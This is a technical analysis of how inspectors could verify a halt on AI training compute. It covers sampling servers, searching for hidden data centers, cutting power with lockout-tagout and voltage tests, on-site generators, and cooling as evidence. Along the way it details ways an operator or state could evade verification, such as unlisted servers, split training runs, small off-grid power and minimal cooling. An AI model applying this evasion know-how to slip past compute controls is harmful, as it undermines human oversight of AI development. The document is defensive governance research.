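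The verifier can set *D* to the number of servers that could complete a violation during the period the certificate covers. At the same rate, 49 servers could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days, so certifying a 30-day halt would require about 741 checks. For a 90-day halt, 17 servers would be enough, and the sample rises to about 2,020. For a year, four would be enough, and the inspector would have to check about 6,589 servers, more than half the site. These figures assume that the whole certificate relies on a single inspection. Ten overlooked servers could reach the draft's lower limit, for further training of existing models, in about 15 days.

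Sampling is far easier if the halt is meant to prevent only frontier training with hundreds of thousands of chips. If half of a site's servers are running, an inspector who checks six at random has about a 98 percent chance of finding at least one that is running.

Shavit's calculations show the same pattern for a different kind of inspection. In his scheme, chips would occasionally save a record of the model in their memory, and inspectors would read these records from a random sample of chips. If an owner had 100,000 H100s, a 90 percent chance of detecting a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 770 chip inspections a year. A run the size of GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, would take 24,300. His scheme needs special firmware on the chips. Checking a shutdown is simpler because any running server is a violation, whatever it has been computing.

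Smaller samples may be enough if the verifier only needs to deter cheating. Shavit assumes that an owner will break the rules only if it can still appear compliant. If 10 servers were in violation, an inspector who checked 837 servers would have an even chance of finding at least one of them. A cautious company might not take that risk, but a state that expects a large military advantage might. A verifier who signs a certificate also needs good reason to believe that the chips are off, which is a stricter standard than deterrence.

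### How a sample can mislead

The calculation covers only the servers on the list. If the operator leaves a server in a locked side room off the list, that server cannot be in the sample, however many servers the inspector checks. Inspectors therefore have to find the listed servers on the floor and also walk the floor looking for unlisted ones.

The operator also must not know the sample in advance. The verifier should draw it after the operator has signed the declaration, and inspectors should reach the chosen servers before anyone can prepare them. If inspectors take an hour to move between halls, somebody may have time to switch off a server or move one to fill a gap. Inspectors can reduce this risk by having colleagues watch the halls while they work.

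The checks can also fail. If a check detects a live server only nine times out of ten, the sample for 125 violations must rise from 296 to about 329. Lu and colleagues deal with imperfect instruments by combining rough measurements of many items with more accurate measurements of a few. In a nuclear store, a rough measurement can show that a container is empty but may not detect that a little material is missing.

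The same approach works for servers. An inspector in the aisle can see an empty rack but not an empty slot inside a closed server. If an operator had removed 1,000 chips by taking 125 whole servers but kept those servers on the list, inspectors would probably find one missing after checking for about 296 of the listed servers. If the operator had instead taken one chip from each of 1,000 servers, inspectors would see no gaps from the aisle, but would probably find a missing chip after opening about 37 servers chosen at random. A sensible inspection would therefore look at every rack and open a random sample of servers.

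How long these checks take depends heavily on what each one involves. Shavit estimates that an inspector could verify at least 1,000 chips a year, particularly if the owner brings them to a central place. At 1,000 a year, one inspector would need more than two years to check the 2,368 chips in 296 servers. But Shavit's inspectors would read each chip's records and examine it for physical tampering, which takes much longer than checking that a server is present and has no power.

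### Searching for undeclared sites

Even a perfect count of the example site would not account for chips elsewhere, and public data on those is incomplete. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, has identified the facilities that hold roughly three million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about 15 percent. It has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this number, ten times the count at the example site, as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

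Epoch AI looked only for large facilities that it could confirm from public sources, so the untraced chips aren't necessarily hidden. Many probably belong to small companies that nobody has asked. However, smugglers have moved some of them, and Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and one million H100s have been smuggled into China. Buyers of smuggled chips have a reason not to declare them.

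Satellites can search without the suspected country's permission. They look for signs that a building uses and cools far more power than its size would suggest. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how these signs change as a site gets smaller:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Similar sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | very large installation | few; hard to conceal, but possible |
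| 10,000 | about 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335–1,325 data centers this large or larger, plus some factories |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | ordinary air-conditioning units | millions of commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100s would fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, and the smallest site in the table would fit inside a 12-meter shipping container. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-meter building would be unusual. The heat a site gives off is another possible sign, unless the operator has masked it.

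The evidence for a cutoff near 10 MW is thin. It comes from a test of a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that classifies satellite images. The program found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Those four drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW, so the test provides no evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten say, a verifier cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s.

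Utility records are a separate check, because AI data centers often use a large, steady amount of electricity day and night, whereas consumption in most commercial buildings rises and falls. But aluminum smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run continuously, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some of which can draw up to 500 MW. So a utility would notice a 10 MW load but couldn't tell from the load alone what it was for. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to sites with suspicious power use, even if that means visiting every aluminum smelter. This method needs the utility's cooperation, and it can miss a site that generates its own power.

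Governments could also look for unusual chip imports in customs data and for large hardware purchases in financial records. Wasil and colleagues note that customs data would miss chips made in the country and that shell companies could obscure the payments. Sensors that detect vibration or noise from cooling equipment could help confirm a suspected underground site, but they must be close to it, so they are little use for searching a whole country.

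Human sources depend less on how a building looks. Building and running a data center takes construction workers, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might report it. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programs as very useful for international verification of clusters from 16 to 100,000 H100s. That seems optimistic for small sites, which, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. Paying whistleblowers may help. The American program for reporting securities fraud gives them 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties, and Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three people received $83 million. An authoritarian government could still prevent its employees from contacting inspectors. Regular in-person interviews would make this harder, but inspectors can only interview employees they know about.

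Scher and colleagues combine these methods in a timetable that gives large clusters priority. Authorities would find and begin monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by about day 100. Clusters just above 16 H100s could take until the second year. The deadlines roughly match how long a cluster of each size would need to complete a prohibited training run, so smaller clusters can be found later. Authorities would be monitoring most of the chips early, because a few large facilities hold most of them. Scher and colleagues assume that governments will have spent time locating the larger clusters before the agreement takes effect.

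### Why verifiers might track chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart argue that tracking chips would be more reliable than searching for data centers, mainly because a state could probably hide small sites. By their estimate, a site with 5,000 H100s would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Around 500 data centers worldwide have more than 10 MW of capacity, so a small AI cluster could share a building with other computers. Some military equipment could also power such a cluster, since more than 100 American naval reactors each produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts.

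Searching by building would also involve many sites that have nothing to do with the halt. In 2024, non-AI work used more than 80 percent of data centers' electricity. Some of these buildings house classified government networks, and their owners would resist inspection. An agreement about AI chips gives inspectors a narrower reason to enter, and inspectors searching by building would have to check each one for AI chips anyway.

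The supply chain also makes chips easier to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced chips, only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only one makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think this concentration makes it feasible to follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, or to stop production if tracking fails. If that worked, the search for hidden hardware would be needed only once, when the agreement began.

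The supply chain is less helpful for an immediate halt, though. Factories have already shipped most of the chips that need to stop, and sales records show who bought them more reliably than where they are now, so finding them still requires searching for buildings. Scher and Thiergart recommend both approaches, with more weight on chips. Scher and colleagues would also move chips from small sites into a limited number of monitored facilities and offer to pay owners who gave theirs up. Governments could also buy broken chips so that nobody repaired them for use elsewhere.

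### Training spread over many sites

Hidden sites are a greater concern if they can work together. In distributed training, several data centers train copies of the same model on different data and regularly combine the results. The connections between sites are slower than those inside a data center, so exchanging results can slow training. Researchers have reduced these delays by having sites exchange results less often. Google had trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers by the end of 2023, although it used its own high-speed network.

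Scher and Thiergart consider 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each, which together would have as many chips as the example site. Each would draw well under 10 MW. They think a state determined to break an agreement would split up the work even if doing so raised the cost by 30 percent. Their evidence on distributed training dates from 2024 and comes partly from small academic experiments, so the added cost for a large covert run is uncertain.

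Distributed training also makes violations at declared sites harder to detect, because an operator could leave a few servers running at each of several sites. Suppose there were ten sites like the example site and the 125 servers in violation were spread evenly among them. An inspector who checked 296 servers at only one site would have about a 26 percent chance of finding a violation. To restore the chance to 95 percent, inspectors would have to check 296 servers at each of the ten sites, or 2,960 in all.

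Shavit considers a similar problem, in which a government makes several companies contribute chips to one training run. He proposes treating all the world's chips as one pool. Catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would then take about 232,000 chip inspections a year and roughly 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021, so an agency of similar size might be able to catch runs of that scale. Catching smaller runs would take many more inspections.

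The opposing view is that violations large enough to matter would remain hard to hide. Scher and Thiergart accept that searching for data centers might work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips were a concern. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city, according to Scher and colleagues, and its transmission lines show up in satellite images. An operator could bury the lines, but the construction would be slow and visible. Splitting the hardware among smaller sites avoids some of these signs but creates others, since every site needs a building, a power supply, staff and chips missing from the records.

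This is more convincing for large violations than for small ones. Hiding 200,000 chips for training on the scale that the hardwired pause targets would take 200 sites of 1,000 chips each, and a single informant at any of them could expose the project. Under the draft agreement, 1,000 chips are enough for a violation, and one site with the same kind of chillers as a hospital could hold them all.

Missing chips therefore limit what anyone can certify about the world as a whole. Shavit makes this point about older chips, which limit how small a training run his system could reliably detect. A million missing H100s, if they could all work together, could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁷ operations in 30 days, about 2,600 times the draft agreement's limit. To rule out any prohibited run in that time, the verifier would have to account for all but about 390 of them.

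## Disconnecting the power

After finding a listed server, an inspector must show that no electricity can reach its chips before certifying them as de-energized. Disconnecting one cord or one power source may not be enough, because engineers design data centers to keep servers running when a source fails.

### Places to cut the supply

A circuit is closed when current can flow through it and open when a gap stops the current. The site's transformers are in a substation, and its switchgear consists of cabinets of large switches and circuit breakers. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) has batteries that bridge short interruptions. Distribution units then split the supply into smaller circuits for rows of racks, and outlets or a metal bar in each rack feed its servers.

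The table shows what a verifier can conclude from a gap at each point. The times are rough because they depend on the equipment and the number of electricians the operator has.

| Open connection | What it proves | What could still power the chips | What else is affected | Time to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid line | No power arrives on that line | Other lines, generators, batteries | Everything without backup goes off | Minutes for a switch, days for a removed section of line |
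| Substation transformer | No power passes through that transformer | Other transformers, generators, batteries | Halls that depend on it go off | Minutes to hours |
| Main switchgear | No power passes through that panel | Links to other halls, batteries, generators connected further along | The hall's cooling and lighting may go off too | Seconds by remote control, about an hour for a removed breaker |
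| Generator output | That generator cannot supply the site | The grid, batteries, other generators | The site loses some backup | Seconds to an hour |
| UPS batteries | Those batteries cannot supply the racks | The grid, generators | The site loses protection against short interruptions | Minutes |
| Distribution unit output | That unit feeds no racks | A second unit serving the same racks, batteries inside racks | Network and storage equipment in those rows may go off | Seconds for a breaker, about an hour for a removed link |
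| Rack supply | That supply feeds no servers | The rack's second supply, batteries inside the rack | Other equipment in the rack goes off | Minutes |
| All of a server's power cords | No outside power reaches that server | Nothing until somebody reconnects a cord | Nothing else | Minutes |
| Board holding the chips, removed from the server | Those chips cannot run in that server | Another server, if somebody installs the board there | Nothing else | Under an hour |

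Cutting the grid connection alone might not stop any chips, because data centers have backup power for grid outages. IT Brew's Billy Hurley describes data center technicians in North Carolina who prepared to spend 48 hours on site during a snowstorm, checking generators and fuel lines. Generators can run for much longer if fuel is delivered.

Unplugging every cord from a server cuts it off from all outside power sources, but the example site has 12,500 servers with several cords each. Cutting the power partway along the distribution chain requires far fewer disconnections, but the verifier then has to check that no other source feeds the circuits downstream.

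### Remote-controlled breakers and visible gaps

A breaker's contacts are inside a closed case, so an inspector usually sees only a handle or an indicator. Many large breakers also have a motor and control circuit that let staff open and close them from a control room, at a safe distance from any electrical explosion. The operator of a halted site could use the same controls to close a breaker seconds after the inspector left. The operator also owns the screen that shows the breaker's position, so the screen is no better evidence than a job log.

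American workplace safety law distinguishes between controls and physical disconnection. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) standard *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* is meant to protect workers from machines that start unexpectedly. It defines an energy-isolating device as a mechanical device that physically prevents energy from passing. Manually operated breakers and disconnect switches qualify, but push buttons, selector switches and similar controls do not.

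A verifier can ask for a gap in the circuit that inspectors can see. Electricians can take out a removable metal link, slide a breaker out of its compartment, or unbolt a section of busbar, the thick metal bar that carries current through switchgear. Some disconnect switches have a window that shows the separated blades and a handle that accepts a padlock. Software cannot close these gaps. Someone has to enter the room to refit a part or remove a lock, and a camera can record them doing so.

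Some visible gaps are still easy to close. Many data centers supply racks from a busway, an enclosed track of conductors with plug-in units that draw power from it. Manufacturers sell some of these units as "hot swappable", meaning that a worker can insert them while the track is live. In a letter, OSHA (2025) warned that this risks an electrical explosion and said that employers must normally cut power to the track first. An operator hiding a violation might accept the risk, so the verifier should ask for a gap that disconnects the whole track.

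### What stays live after a normal shutdown

A supercomputer can still be receiving power when its owner considers it off. HPE's *Power Off Compute Cabinets* gives shutdown instructions for the company's liquid-cooled Cray EX cabinets and the ordinary racks beside them. After users' jobs have ended, an administrator sends a command that switches off the computing and network modules, then uses the management software to check whether every unit is off. At this stage, a light on the cabinet's power supplies still indicates incoming current, and the same software can switch the modules on again.

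Staff then turn off the breakers on the cabinet's power distribution units by hand. The light turns amber for about 30 seconds, then goes out. This step is stronger evidence of a shutdown than the software command, because software can't turn these manual breakers back on. But the cabinet's 480-volt busbars are still live, and HPE warns that "Facility power must be disconnected to completely remove power from the cabinet."

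The ordinary racks, which are closer to those at the example site, typically have two distribution units each, so one can take over from the other. These units also stay live with their breakers off, until staff unplug them or cut the building's supply. In both kinds of cabinet, turning the breakers back on would restore power to the servers. The shutdown also does not include the management computers, and in one configuration a coolant pump may keep running because it draws power from a different cabinet. An inspector who finds a running pump therefore has to trace its supply before drawing any conclusion.

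### Lockout and the test for voltage

Electricians face a similar problem to the verifier's, since their lives depend on a circuit being dead and staying dead. Their standard method is lockout-tagout. The electrical version in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Selection and use of work practices* (2022), sets out these steps:

1. Workers disconnect the equipment from every source of electricity.
2. They release stored electrical energy, for example by discharging capacitors, and block other stored energy that could make the circuit live again.
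3. They put a lock and a tag on each switch they have opened. The lock holds the switch open, and the tag forbids anyone to close it.
4. A qualified person tries the controls, or checks in another way, to make sure that the equipment cannot restart.
5. A qualified person tests the parts themselves for voltage, including voltage from an unexpected source.

EC&M's *Establishing an Electrically Safe Work Condition* (2017) reports that the national standard for electrical safety also calls for grounding where necessary, which means connecting the dead conductors to the earth. If somebody restores power by mistake, the current flows to ground and trips the breaker. Grounding would help a verifier too, because an operator would have to find and remove the connections before restarting.

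The voltage test matters because the earlier steps can fail unnoticed. In reply to a safety consultant, OSHA (2012) said that an indicator light wired to a disconnect switch could not replace the test and could serve only as a second sign that the switch was open. A circuit can be live even when its main switch is open, because power can reach it from the side that normally only consumes power (backfeed). Workers also sometimes open the wrong switch. For these reasons, OSHA generally requires the test at the parts a worker will touch, not at a distant point on the circuit.

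A verifier should likewise test at the racks and servers. A voltage test at a server's input detects any live source, including a cable missing from the drawings, whereas a test at the switchgear would miss a source connected between the switchgear and the server. The verifier can test at the server without understanding the operator's whole electrical system, although inspectors still need to know where each source is to disconnect it.

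### When the staff may be cheating

Lockout-tagout is designed for sites where everyone wants the power to stay off. It protects workers from their colleagues' mistakes. A verifier also has to consider site staff who restore power on purpose, so several of the steps need to change.

Under OSHA's rule, the employer supplies the locks and can remove the lock of a worker who has left the site, after making reasonable efforts to contact them. If a halt allowed the same exception, an operator could remove the verifier's locks whenever the inspectors went home. The verifier should therefore bring its own locks and keep the only keys. OSHA's procedure for teams is a better model, because each worker adds a personal lock and the power stays off until the last lock is removed. Under the draft agreement from Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese inspectors could each lock the same switch.

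OSHA expects locks to resist removal except by excessive force or tools such as bolt cutters, which an operator will have. A lock therefore mainly prevents accidental restarts and makes it harder for the operator to pass off a deliberate restart as an accident. The verifier also needs seals that show whether anyone has removed the lock.

The attempt to restart is weaker evidence in a halt. Firmware handles a server's power button, and an operator could program the server to ignore it, so a server that fails to start may still have power. The voltage test avoids this problem as long as the verifier owns the instrument. For circuits above 600 volts, the federal rule requires workers to check the tester immediately before and after use. A verifier should check it at every voltage, using its own portable voltage source, because a broken tester gives the same reading as a dead circuit.

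The tester also has to suit the supply. Common non-contact testers detect only alternating current, but some racks distribute direct current. Saxena (2026), in *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink*, reports growing interest in 800-volt direct-current systems for new AI hardware. Low voltages also need checking. The federal rule generally lets workers leave parts below 50 volts live because they are less likely to injure anyone, but a 48-volt supply can run a rack of AI servers.

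Inspectors should also wait before testing, because the UPS batteries may still be supplying the racks with voltage that may soon disappear. A single test just after the batteries run out could miss a generator that starts later. Repeating the test after an hour would deal with both problems. High-voltage work requires training, so the inspection team needs its own electricians. The operator's staff could still open the switches, as long as the inspection team's electricians do the testing.

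### Generators and batteries at AI campuses

Cutting the grid connection became less useful as AI companies began to build their own power plants. Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026) cites figures from the market research firm Cleanview showing that off-grid gas plants built for American data centers had 4.9 GW of capacity in operation and 15.8 GW under construction. The operating plants alone could supply 49 sites the size of the example site. Companies build their own plants mainly because a grid connection can take as long as a decade.

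Estimates of how much more will be built are much less certain. Newsroom America puts planned capacity at more than 115 GW as of October 2026. Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026) cites Global Energy Monitor's count of 189 GW, though the group's analyst said it was almost impossible to tell which proposals were realistic. In March, Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) put operating capacity worldwide at only 2 GW. The firms count differently, so the gap between 2 and 4.9 GW is not a reliable measure of growth. The operating plants matter most to a verifier, and some of them are at the largest AI sites.

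The AI infrastructure company Crusoe built a 300 MW gas plant at Abilene, Texas, to supplement its grid supply, according to Saxena. The plant's capacity is three times what the example site needs. TechRadar's *Data center providers are turning to old jet engines* reports that xAI installed eight converted jet engines to supply its Colossus 2 complex. Each can generate up to 50 MW, so two could run the example site. Anthropic reportedly took over orders for 1.7 GW of gas generators in September 2026 (Cybernews, *SpaceX and Anthropic are turning to gas to power AI*, 2026).

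Some sites have no grid connection. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* reports that data centers with their own power plants do not need approval from ERCOT, which manages most of the Texas grid, and cites a Chevron gas plant planned solely for a Microsoft data center. A grid company would have no line to cut at such a site. Permit records may not show all of the generators on a site, since Newsroom America reports that xAI ran some of its turbines in Memphis without permits.

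At the rate Scher and colleagues assume, the example site would need 2.8 hours at 100 MW to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and would use about 280 megawatt-hours (MWh). Running fewer chips would take longer but use about the same energy. The table compares that amount of energy with three energy stores that a site of this size might have.

| Energy store | Energy available | Training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
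| UPS batteries that carry the full load for 5 minutes | 8 MWh | 0.03 |
| Large batteries that deliver 100 MW for 4 hours | 400 MWh | 1.4 |
| Diesel for 24 hours at full load | 2,400 MWh | 8.6 |

UPS batteries alone are therefore a minor concern if nothing recharges them. Larger batteries are becoming more useful to AI companies because the power needed for training rises and falls sharply. According to analysts at S&P Global, the uses of batteries at data centers include smoothing these swings, supporting on-site gas plants and replacing some diesel backup. One unnamed source told the journalist Naureen Malik that batteries at xAI's Memphis site reduce the strain on gas turbines that had developed cracks.

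A verifier can disconnect a generator's output like any other supply, and can also cut off its fuel. OSHA counts a valve in a pipe as an energy-isolating device, and a solid plate bolted across the pipe as a form of lock. One such plate could stop every turbine on a gas line. Diesel generators have their own tanks, so inspectors would have to disconnect or drain each tank. A battery's terminals stay live even when nothing is connected to them, so the gap has to be between the battery and the servers.

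Large power plants are hard to hide from an inspector on site, and Scher and colleagues think it unlikely that any large data center gets its power through buried transmission lines. Small violations are harder to rule out, because an ordinary underground cable or a generator on a truck can supply 1 MW, enough for 1,000 chips.

### Shutting down the whole site or only some servers

Besides the emergency shutdown of a whole data center, Scher and Thiergart describe a narrower option, in which the operator unplugs particular chips or servers and leaves the rest running.

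Scher and Thiergart reserve a complete shutdown for emergencies and short transitions, since AI systems might be producing great economic value or supporting critical services. Cutting the power would also shut down the computers of other users in the building. They therefore recommend keeping AI chips apart from important non-AI computing, which has to be done before an emergency. Malik cites estimates that unplanned downtime costs a data center between thousands and hundreds of thousands of dollars a minute. Even at $1,000 a minute, a 30-day halt would cost about $43 million.

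Cutting all power would also turn off equipment that keeps people safe. The federal electrical rule allows an employer to leave a circuit live for reasons that include the loss of emergency alarms, ventilation in hazardous areas and lighting. The verifier's cameras need power too. A "complete" shutdown would therefore probably leave a small supply for these uses.

The advantage of disconnecting the power is that a verifier might be able to confirm it from outside the site. But the verifier would need to know what generators the site has, which has become harder since Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024. If a site has its own 300 MW gas plant, the verifier would have to measure or disconnect the plant as well as the grid line, because every chip could still be running when the grid meter reads zero.

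Unplugging only the AI servers is less disruptive, because other work can continue. Scher and Thiergart suggest verifying it with cameras or inspections. They think a check from outside might also work if AI and non-AI chips need very different amounts of power or cooling. This is plausible for a site where AI servers use most of the power, but elsewhere a few AI servers could go unnoticed within the normal variation of everything else. The building also still has power, so inspectors have to watch many small gaps between disconnected servers and working circuits instead of a few large ones.

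### Where to disconnect the example site

At the example site, a good place to disconnect the power is at the output of the distribution units, between the UPS and the racks. Suppose the site has 200 of these units in 100 pairs. Each pair feeds 125 servers, and either unit can carry the load if the other fails. Electricians would remove a link or a section of busbar at each of the 200 outputs. This would cut off the servers whether their power comes from the grid, the generators or the UPS batteries. Fire alarms, lighting and cameras can stay on if they draw from other circuits. If each server had six power cords, unplugging the servers instead would mean pulling 75,000 cords, and replacement cords are cheap.

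Inspectors would then test for voltage at the racks. A single missed unit would leave 1,000 chips with power. Inspectors testing servers at random would need to sample about 296 for a 95 percent chance of finding one that still has power, but if they tested one rack on every output, they would find the missed unit after at most 200 tests. The second method relies on the operator's map of which unit feeds which rack. If the inspectors doubt the map, they can test both inputs of every rack. With four servers in each rack, that would take 6,250 tests, which 20 inspectors could finish in about ten and a half hours at two minutes a test.

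Inspectors should still test a random sample of individual servers, because a separate cable could power a few machines without going through the rack's inputs. They should also look for batteries inside the racks and disconnect any they find. Opening the generator outputs and the main switches that serve only the racks would add a second barrier, so refitting one link would not be enough to restore power.

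Without that second barrier, a restart could be quick. Even if the verifier took the removed links away, a machine shop could make new ones from copper bar. If a team of electricians needed an hour to refit a link, ten teams could restore the whole site in ten hours, since they would need to reconnect only one unit from each pair. One team could bring back 1,000 chips in an hour, and those chips would then take about 12 days to reach the draft agreement's limit. The disconnection therefore protects against a small restart only if somebody notices the restart within that time.

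## What removing the cooling proves

A verifier might try to prevent a quick restart by removing the cooling as well as the power, because a chip that can't shed its heat has to slow down or switch off. Inspectors can also check for heat, since running chips always produce it, and cooling is more useful as this kind of evidence than as a way to stop chips.

### From electricity to heat

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses leaves it as heat. *ETCInfer* (2026), a paper on a system for scheduling AI inference, treats a GPU board's heat output as about equal to its electrical draw. *Data Center Temperature Rise During a Cooling System Outage*, a white paper by Lin, Zhang and VanGilder from the equipment maker Schneider Electric, applies the same rule to a whole data center. A site that draws 100 MW must therefore remove about 100 MW of heat while it runs.

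A simple equation gives the amount of coolant this takes:

heat removed per second = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

Specific heat is the energy needed to warm one kilogram of a substance by one degree Celsius, about 4,180 joules for water. If water warms by 10 degrees as it passes through the servers, each kilogram carries away 41,800 joules. Removing 1 MW, or a million joules a second, takes about 24 kg of water a second. The whole example site needs about 2,400 kg a second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in 17 minutes. Air holds much less heat per cubic meter, so removing 1 MW with the same temperature rise takes about 83 cubic meters of air a second.

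Water can remove far more heat by evaporating. Each kilogram that evaporates absorbs about 2.4 million joules, so 1 MW of heat evaporates roughly 36 tonnes a day and 100 MW about 3,600 tonnes.

### How heat leaves a data center

In an air-cooled data center, fans in each server blow room air over the chips. Air handlers, large fan units with cold-water coils, then cool the air again. The water carries the heat to a chiller, a refrigeration machine that releases the heat outdoors, often through a cooling tower that evaporates water. A dry cooler blows outdoor air over sealed pipes instead, without evaporating water.

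Liquid cooling brings the coolant to the chips themselves. In one common design, a metal cold plate sits on each chip. A coolant distribution unit pumps water through the plates and passes the heat to the building's own water loop. Cold plates typically cover only the hottest parts of a server, which produce 70 to 80 percent of its heat (Davis and Bizo, 2023, *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling*). Fans usually remove the rest. Another design, immersion cooling, puts the whole server in a fluid that does not conduct electricity.

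H100s can run with either air or liquid cooling. *Cooling Matters* (2025) compared two H100 servers and found that in production work the air-cooled one drew 6.2 kW on average and the liquid-cooled one 5.2 kW. *HeatCache* (2026) describes servers that combine the two methods, with a sealed liquid loop inside each case that needs no coolant from the building. So an inspector who finds the building's coolant pipes drained still has to check whether air is cooling the chips.

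Removing the chillers may also change little, because some sites barely use them. The Green Grid's *Data center efficiency and reliability at wider operating ranges* (2013) notes that cooling with outdoor air can sometimes make mechanical cooling unnecessary. The GPU cluster in *A GPU Spatial Processing System for CHIME* (2020), which processes signals from a Canadian radio telescope, sheds its heat through a dry cooler. Liquid cooling can work with quite warm water. Data Center Frontier's *CoolIT and Accelsius Push Data Center Liquid Cooling Limits* reports a manufacturer's claim to have cooled a 250 kW rack with 40°C water, which a dry cooler could supply in most weather.

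### How quickly chips overheat

By a rough calculation, a server's chips could start to throttle, or slow their clocks to produce less heat, about a minute after the coolant stops. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) estimates that eight GPUs, with the metal and water around them, absorb 12,000 joules for each degree they warm. At 5.2 kW, they would warm from 60 to 85 degrees in about 58 seconds (12,000 × 25 ÷ 5,200). NVIDIA's older V100 chip starts to throttle at about 85 degrees, according to *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026). A real chip would probably throttle sooner, because it gets hot before the metal and water around it, while the calculation assumes that everything warms together.

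In 2017, *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers*, by Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia, measured these times on a rack of 14 servers with cold plates on their processors. The researchers switched off both coolant pumps. At full load, the most powerful processors began to throttle after 23 seconds with coolant initially at 45°C and after 34 seconds with coolant initially at 20°C. Idle processors lasted more than five minutes. These were ordinary processors of up to 160 watts, whereas an H100 can draw 700.

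Davis and Bizo give estimates for several kinds of liquid cooling. For air cooling, Lin and colleagues simulated a 400 kW room that lost all cooling, and Mission Critical's *Maintaining Cooling in a Hot Crisis* reports a study by Opengate Data Systems.

| System | Time after cooling stops | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cold plates with water | seconds | estimate, Davis and Bizo |
| Cold plates with a boiling coolant | 30–60 seconds until servers are affected | estimate, Davis and Bizo |
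| Immersion tank | minutes, often tens of minutes | estimate, Davis and Bizo |
| Cold plates on ordinary processors, full load | 23–34 seconds to throttling | measured, Alkharabsheh and colleagues |
| Same processors, 25 percent load | 56–82 seconds to throttling | measured, Alkharabsheh and colleagues |
| Same processors, idle | 305–353 seconds to the same point | measured, Alkharabsheh and colleagues |
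| Air-cooled room, 400 kW | about 5 minutes until too hot everywhere | simulated, Lin and colleagues |
| Air-cooled cabinets, 5 kW each | shutdown within 3 minutes | Opengate study |

The four servers in one of the example site's racks would draw about 32 kW, more than six times as much as an Opengate cabinet, so they would probably overheat sooner if they relied on air. Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* claims that a high-power chip can reach its limit in under a second. Vertiv sells backup power for cooling systems, so it has a reason to stress the danger. Public measurements of recent AI chips are scarce. ASHRAE, an American society of heating and cooling engineers, has asked for research into what happens when processors of up to 1,000 watts lose their coolant.

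These times also depend on which part of the cooling stops. Engineered Systems' *The Heat Is On But the CRACs Are Off Now What* points out that if the chillers fail but the pumps keep running, the cold water already in the pipes can cool the servers for a while. A partial failure may not matter. When Alkharabsheh and colleagues stopped one of their two pumps, the coolant flow fell by about a third, but the processors ran normally.

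### What could still run without the main cooling

A whole site cannot run at full load without cooling. The servers would slow down or switch off within minutes, and an operator could not secretly improvise a way to move 2,400 kg of water a second. The claim that chips cannot compute without cooling is much weaker when only some of them are running.

| Chips running | Heat | Water flow with a 10-degree rise | Water evaporated instead |
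|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 2,400 kg/s | 3,600 tonnes a day |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 240 kg/s | 360 tonnes a day |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 24 kg/s | 36 tonnes a day |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 2.4 kg/s | 3.6 tonnes a day |
| 8 (one server) | 8 kW | 0.2 kg/s | 0.3 tonnes a day |

Running one percent of the site takes only one percent of its cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the air-cooled chillers found on hospitals and hotels as long boxes rated at a few hundred tons each. A refrigeration ton is about 3.5 kW, so one 300-ton chiller could cool 1,000 chips. If evaporation removed all the heat, running those chips for about 12 days, long enough to reach the draft agreement's limit, would use about 420 tonnes of water, a sixth of an Olympic pool. A garden hose supplies about as much water as a single server needs.

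Servers running at reduced power also need less cooling. In tests by Alkharabsheh and colleagues, with the server fans running and the room still cool, the temperature of a throttled processor leveled off and it kept working slowly. They considered such a server practically useless, which is true for a business, but even at 1 percent of its speed, the whole example site would match 1,000 chips at full speed. The site probably could not keep this up without any cooling, because 12,500 servers give off a lot of heat even when they do little work.

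A few servers could run with less cooling. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* also estimates that, with no coolant flowing, each watt of heat escaping through a server's case raises the server's temperature 0.08°C above the room's. In a room at 25°C, a server could therefore give off 750 watts indefinitely without exceeding 85°C. That is about the draw of one H100 at full power. The 0.08°C figure is a rough design estimate, but it suggests that a server can still do some work without coolant.

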